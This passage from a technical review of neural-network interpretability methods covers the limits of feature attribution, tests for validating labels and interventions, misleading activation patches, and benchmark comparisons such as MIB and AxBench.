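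Both papers measure success by how well the recovered terms predict the output for random masks. These masks hide half of the input on average, so a good score may be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary text. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, because the annotations list the relevant items but not how they combine.

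### Equal scores for different contents

A score can't describe what a unit does, even when nothing interacts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* of a network that adds four numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, and another holds the sum of the last two. For the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 2, each unit holds 7 and the output is 14. Integrated gradients gives both units a score of 7, although they add different inputs. An interaction score wouldn't distinguish them either, because the interaction between them is zero.

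The researchers say integrated gradients correctly measures how much each unit contributes, so this isn't a flaw in the method. To find out what the units hold, we can patch in activations from another input, such as 1, 1, 5 and 2. Patching the first unit changes its value to 2 and the output to 9. Patching the second changes nothing, because the last two numbers are the same in both inputs. We could also trace each unit back to the inputs, which would give 3 and 4 for the first unit and 5 and 2 for the second.

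### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The exclusive-or example shows that this conclusion isn't safe. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Completeness here compares the model's output with its average over the baselines. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

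The theorem applies to any two ways the output could respond as one input varies near its current value, such as rising and falling. A user who sees only the attributions has to decide which response the model has. Any rule for deciding has a worst success rate among models whose output rises and another among models whose output falls. The theorem is that these two rates add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

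This requires a set of possible models rich enough to include ones that respond in the chosen way near the current value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks that replace negative numbers with zero can meet this condition if they are large enough. Some of the baseline values must also lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

A single input is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose its current value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls along 2 − x. Both models equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly above 1 would raise A's output and lower B's.

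We can also give the same local behavior any score by changing the model's value at the baseline. If we change model A so that it equals 6 at the baseline but still rises near 1, the score becomes 1 − 6 = −5. For a model with many inputs, the proof uses functions that depend on only one input. Linearity reduces these to the single-input case, and completeness then determines the score.

The counterexample contains no interactions, so adding interaction scores wouldn't help. The score fails because it depends on the baseline, which may be far from the values we are asking about. The gradient at x = 1 does distinguish the two models, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient answers such questions reliably if the change is small enough, but it can fail for larger changes.

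### Does this happen in trained networks?

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that models with misleading attributions exist, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of real data or the training process could make attributions more informative than the theorem guarantees.

They offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond unusual models. The first uses simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

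They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied one input by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked how well attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

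The test of direction has a weakness that the theorem doesn't share. The researchers predicted that increasing an input would raise the output if its score was high enough. But if the model is f(x) = 2x, x is −1 and the baseline is 0, the score is −2, even though increasing x would raise the output. For the tables, the researchers shifted every input to have a mean of zero, so many values were below a baseline of zero and their scores had the wrong sign for this prediction. This may be one reason why integrated gradients usually did better with each input's minimum as the baseline. The researchers chose their rule because published applications use attributions in this way, so the experiment is a fair warning about that practice, but weaker evidence about what a careful user could learn from the scores.

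The researchers advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. To check whether an output is sensitive to one input, we can try random values near the current one. If the output never changes in this range, we will never wrongly conclude that it is sensitive. If 10% of the values change the output, 22 runs give us about a 90% chance of finding one. The number of runs needed rises quickly when several inputs can change together. In the researchers' example, detecting whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change.

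### Rankings that change after retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) makes a different claim, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it matches the order of the scores in a given model, and stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores add up.

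The proof assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some trained models score the first higher and others score the second higher. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because one fixed ranking can't match models that order the two inputs differently. Whether the result applies in practice therefore depends on this assumption.

The paper's argument that models will inevitably disagree on how to rank inputs applies to interchangeable inputs, meaning that swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, including their relation to the label. Correlation alone isn't enough, because if one of two correlated inputs has a much stronger effect on the label, every well-trained model might rank it first. The paper describes one step of the argument, which rules out exact ties between scores, as informal.

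The paper is a May 2026 manuscript by three independent researchers and shows no sign of peer review. They checked the main proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that real models satisfy the assumption. The paper also misdescribes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that no attribution method can have both completeness and linearity, although integrated gradients has both.

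Their survey of 77 public datasets is more useful evidence. They report unstable attributions in 68% of the datasets, and propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable inputs. The average describes what the training process tends to produce. Someone explaining one particular network doesn't need a ranking that also holds for the others, and the average could be wrong about that network.

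## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Different tests detect different errors in an attribution, and the tests that are easiest to run detect the fewest. For example, a researcher might claim that a direction in a language model represents "French". The label might describe only the texts the researcher read. The direction might also predict French without affecting the output, or affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

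### Plausible labels and held-out examples

To label a direction, researchers usually read the texts that score highest along it. This can rule out a label that doesn't fit those texts, but it can't establish much more. Suppose a direction responds to both French and legal language. A researcher who used a collection of English contracts could label it "legal language", while another who used a collection of French novels could label it "French". Each label would fit the texts that researcher read, but both would be wrong because the direction responds to both kinds of language.

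According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the apparent meaning of neurons in the language model BERT varies with the dataset, possibly because the neurons are polysemantic. A researcher can check for this variation by repeating the labelling on a very different collection of texts.

Predicting labels on held-out examples is a stronger test because the label has to fit texts the researcher hasn't seen. It can rule out a direction that only fits noise in the training examples, but it can't show that the direction detects the concept itself, because a direction that detects a cue accompanying the concept in both sets could also pass.

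Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AXBENCH*, 2025) show how much such cues can matter. They asked a language model to write texts with and without each of 500 concepts, then tested how well different methods could tell the two apart. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes on the activations of two Gemma-2 models scored 0.940. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to either model, scored 0.914. A high detection score on these texts is therefore weak evidence about what the models represent.

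### Random networks and arbitrary labels

Another check is to run the same method on an untrained network. If the explanation barely changes, it depends little on what the trained network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers and redrew the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps. A map that traces the outlines of objects looks convincing even if the network can't recognize any objects.

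Heap and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in 2025 by training them on transformers with random weights. Automated scores for how well a label fits a feature were similar to those for trained transformers. This can happen because a random network still gives each word its own embedding, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Paris", and the label "Paris" will fit it perfectly. A good labelling score therefore isn't evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned, though the result doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

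Interventions can fail this check too, as distributed alignment search did on some of the untrained networks in an earlier section. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a similar finding for a newly initialized language model from CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. CausalGym therefore also reports each method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. If a method does as well on the arbitrary labels, its score reflects its ability to impose a pattern on the network rather than find one already there.

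### Stability across data and training runs

Repeating an analysis on new data, or on a network or autoencoder trained from a different random start, can show that a finding was an accident of one run. Many sparse autoencoder features fail this test, as an earlier section described.

Researchers can also use stability to choose what goes into an explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team recalculated the importance of each connection in a model on many resamples of the data. The team discarded connections that seemed to help the model on one sample and hurt it on another. Combined with two other changes to how the team selected connections, this matched or slightly improved on the leading method in most of the settings the team entered, but did much worse in one.

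A stable result can still be wrong. Massive activations, for example, can give PCA the same uninformative first component on every sample of texts.

### A patch that works by an unused route

Intervening on a direction can refute the claim that it matters, since changing a direction that matters should change the output. But a change in the output doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how a patch can be misleading, with a small example that Tanyel and Ayvaz also analyze.

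Suppose a network stores its input x in three units as (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2 × second unit + third unit

The output always equals x, and only the third unit carries the information about x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input, although changing it would change the output.

Now we patch along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't involve the third unit. The base input 1 has the activation vector (1, 0, 1), and the source input 3 has (3, 0, 3). Their projections onto the direction are 0.71 and 2.12, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (1, 1, 0). The new vector is (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for the source input.

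The patch uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. Patching everything except this direction doesn't reveal the problem either, because it gives (2, −1, 3) and an output of 1, as if the direction carried all the information. Patching the first two units separately does reveal it, because neither has any effect alone. Another sign is that patching the direction sets the second unit to 1, a value the network never produces.

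Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a language model completing the sentences about Mary and John from an earlier section. Patching one direction in a feedforward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others disputed this interpretation, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. The disagreement is partly about what a direction has to do to count as an explanation. The patch in our example works for controlling the output, but it gives the wrong answer about how the network computes that output.

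### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz start from a related puzzle. On CausalGym, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation vector, even though that vector includes the learned direction. Researchers have often taken a larger effect as a sign that a method isolates a concept more cleanly.

The attribution patching formula from an earlier section explains how this can happen. If δ is the difference between the two activation vectors and g is the gradient of the output, then

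effect of patching along v ≈ (v · δ)(v · g)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to δ · g, the effect of patching the whole vector. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

For example, let the output be the sum of two units, so that g = (1, 1), and let the two inputs differ only in the first unit, with δ = (1, 0):

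| Direction | Change along it | Sensitivity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.92, 0.38) | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| (−0.38, 0.92) | −0.38 | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| Whole vector | | | 1.00 |

The two inputs differ only in the first unit. Patching along the first direction also raises the second unit by 0.35, so it has a larger effect than patching the whole vector. Patching along the other direction undoes this increase. Despite its larger effect, the first direction is not a better description of what changed.

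If all the examples share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect, as a multiple of the whole vector's effect, is

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average change and the gradient. The angle in our example is 45 degrees, which gives 1.21. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last layer, for which the formula gives 3.3. At 90 degrees, patching the whole vector has no effect but some directions still do, as in the misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues described.

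Whether a method finds a direction with a larger effect than replacing the input depends on what its training rewards. Distributed alignment search often uses cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding the method for making the source's answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it on up to 90 tasks in each of 14 language models. At the last layer, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. They then repeated the training from the same starting points, changing only the objective to a squared error that penalized effects above or below that of replacing the input. The resulting effect was typically within about 3% of the target.

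Testing on held-out examples doesn't solve this. On new prompts about cities, the learned direction still exceeded the whole vector in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could, because the extra push works on new cities too.

In earlier layers of six small models, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at about 90% of the 18,221 locations tested. In a film review that included "I cherished it", patching the whole vector at "cherished" had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the learned direction had 86%. When the researchers held the model's attention weights at their original values, the direction's effect fell to 9%. Most of its effect came from making the last word attend more to "cherished", which patching the whole vector doesn't do.

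The birth-year experiment from an earlier section used a squared error, which is safer than cross-entropy, but its target was the other person's decade rather than the effect of patching the whole vector at that layer. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the input also produced effects that were too large in earlier layers, where one location carries only part of the information.

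They recommend reporting the effect of the whole vector beside every learned effect, and repeating the patch with attention held fixed. This takes at most five forward passes per example. These checks can refute the claim that the network itself produces an effect of that size at that location, but they can't show that the direction is the right one. In our three-unit example, the misleading direction would pass because it and the whole vector both change the output by 2.

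### Comparison with a known mechanism

The most demanding test is to run a method on a network whose mechanism we already know. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include such a test in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods. They trained a model to complete the sentences about Mary and John using a known circuit, which is a set of connections between components. Each method scores every connection in the model. The method's result is the probability that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than a random connection from outside it.

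For ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, they measure faithfulness instead. They keep the connections a method ranks highest, replace the activations on the others with values from a different input, and calculate

faithfulness = (kept circuit's score − score with everything replaced) / (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

The score is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. If the full model scores 4, the fully replaced model scores 0 and a circuit scores 3, its faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25, because it leaves out connections that hold the model back. That is good if we want the parts that help the model but bad if we want to explain everything it does. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures: the average faithfulness over many circuit sizes, and the average distance from 1.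 The table shows the known-circuit test and the second measure for two ordinary models on the same task:

| How the method scores connections | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
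| Attribution patching, other input's value | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradient averaged along a path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradient averaged along a path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Averaging the gradient along a path between inputs gave the best results overall on the ordinary models. On the known circuit, it did slightly worse than attribution patching with average replacements, even though that method was much less faithful in GPT-2. So a method can find a set of connections that reproduces a model's behavior without ranking the true connections best. But the known-circuit test covers only one task in one specially trained model, so small differences there may not mean much.

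Patching each connection did worse than random on the known circuit, although it measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples because the method is slow, and it tests connections one at a time. The second seems more likely, because noise from too few examples should push the result towards the random score of 0.5, not below it. Testing connections one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, since removing either one alone changes little.

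### Detecting and steering concepts

Benchmarks also let us compare the methods from earlier sections on the same data. AxBench tests directions on detection and steering. For detection, it checks whether a text's projection onto the direction shows that the concept is present. For steering, it adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request. A language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

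These are the averages over two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | What it is given for each concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 144 labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 144 labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
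| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by labels | 144 labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | The same texts without labels | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | A description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | The 72 texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference in means detects concepts as well as the probe does and steers the model more than twice as well. This fits the earlier distinction between a filter, which reads a property, and a pattern, which describes how the activations change with that property. The direction trained for both detection and steering steers even better because its training rewards changing the output. Asking the model to include the concept still works better than steering with any of these directions.

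PCA probably scored poorly because most concepts aren't the largest source of variation in a varied set of texts. A less likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues gave it only texts that contain the concept, so the difference between texts with and without the concept couldn't contribute to the variance. They found no significant difference in PCA's score when they used all the texts.

Sparse autoencoders have a different disadvantage. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from existing, automatically written descriptions of autoencoder features, and tested the feature each description belonged to. If a description was wrong, they tested the wrong feature. Using labelled texts to choose the feature instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the descriptions were evidently poor. But it did not improve steering, which is a reason not to choose a feature to intervene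 on by how well it classifies.

### A reply in favor of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that sparse autoencoders can steer much better than this. They labelled features in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag it matched best. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each site.

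At several sites, the selected features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. LoRA scored about 0.6 on AxBench for this model. Prompting still did better. Randomly chosen features with their original descriptions gave results close to AxBench's, so the improvement probably comes from choosing and labelling the features differently.

However, Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could steer towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that an autoencoder could steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen's result therefore doesn't show whether a good feature exists for a concept chosen in advance. Their concepts also seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Except for prompting, they took the competing methods' scores from AxBench instead of running those methods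 on the new concepts, where difference in means might also have scored higher.

They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for every concept.

### Locating a variable inside a model

MIB also includes the patching tests on which the mixtures of regions described earlier did well. These tests are harder than steering because a patch has to change one specific variable and nothing else.

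One test uses multiple-choice science questions. Mueller and colleagues propose that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer to the base question is the third option, C, and the right answer to the source question is the first option, labelled X. Patching the position should make the model answer A, the letter of the first option in the base question. Patching the letter should make it answer X. The table gives the percentage of correct responses in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers and in the best layer:

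| Method | Letter, average | Letter, best layer | Position, average | Position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Individual units | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| PCA | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
| Whole vector | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

The ranking of methods for the letter differs between the two columns. In the best layer, patching the whole vector is right every time, presumably because the vector there carries the letter the model is about to produce. That result doesn't require separating one variable from another, so the position is the better test. Distributed alignment search leads in both columns for the position.

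Distributed alignment search also gets the most help, because it learns its directions by intervening on labelled pairs of questions to optimize the benchmark's own measure. The units, principal components and autoencoder features are fixed without labels, and the researchers use labelled interventions only to choose which of them to patch. The fairer comparison is therefore among those three, in which sparse autoencoders generally did no better than individual units. Some of the lead of distributed alignment search could also be the kind of excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, since they found that learned directions often beat the whole vector on both accuracy and the size of the effect.

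No method did well on addition, where Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. The best average was 54% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the results in Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it nonlinearly. When every method fails, we can't tell from the benchmark whether the problem is in the methods or the hypothesis.

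In the 2025 competition, one team added nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search. When tested on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about cities, the simpler of the team's two versions raised the average accuracy over layers from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. The more flexible version did about equally well. On addition, the simpler version scored 53%, compared with 54% for the ordinary linear method.

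Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, because the method may learn to compute the variable itself. They call for more controls before treating the higher scores as evidence about the model. One such control would be to run the same nonlinear methods on untrained networks.
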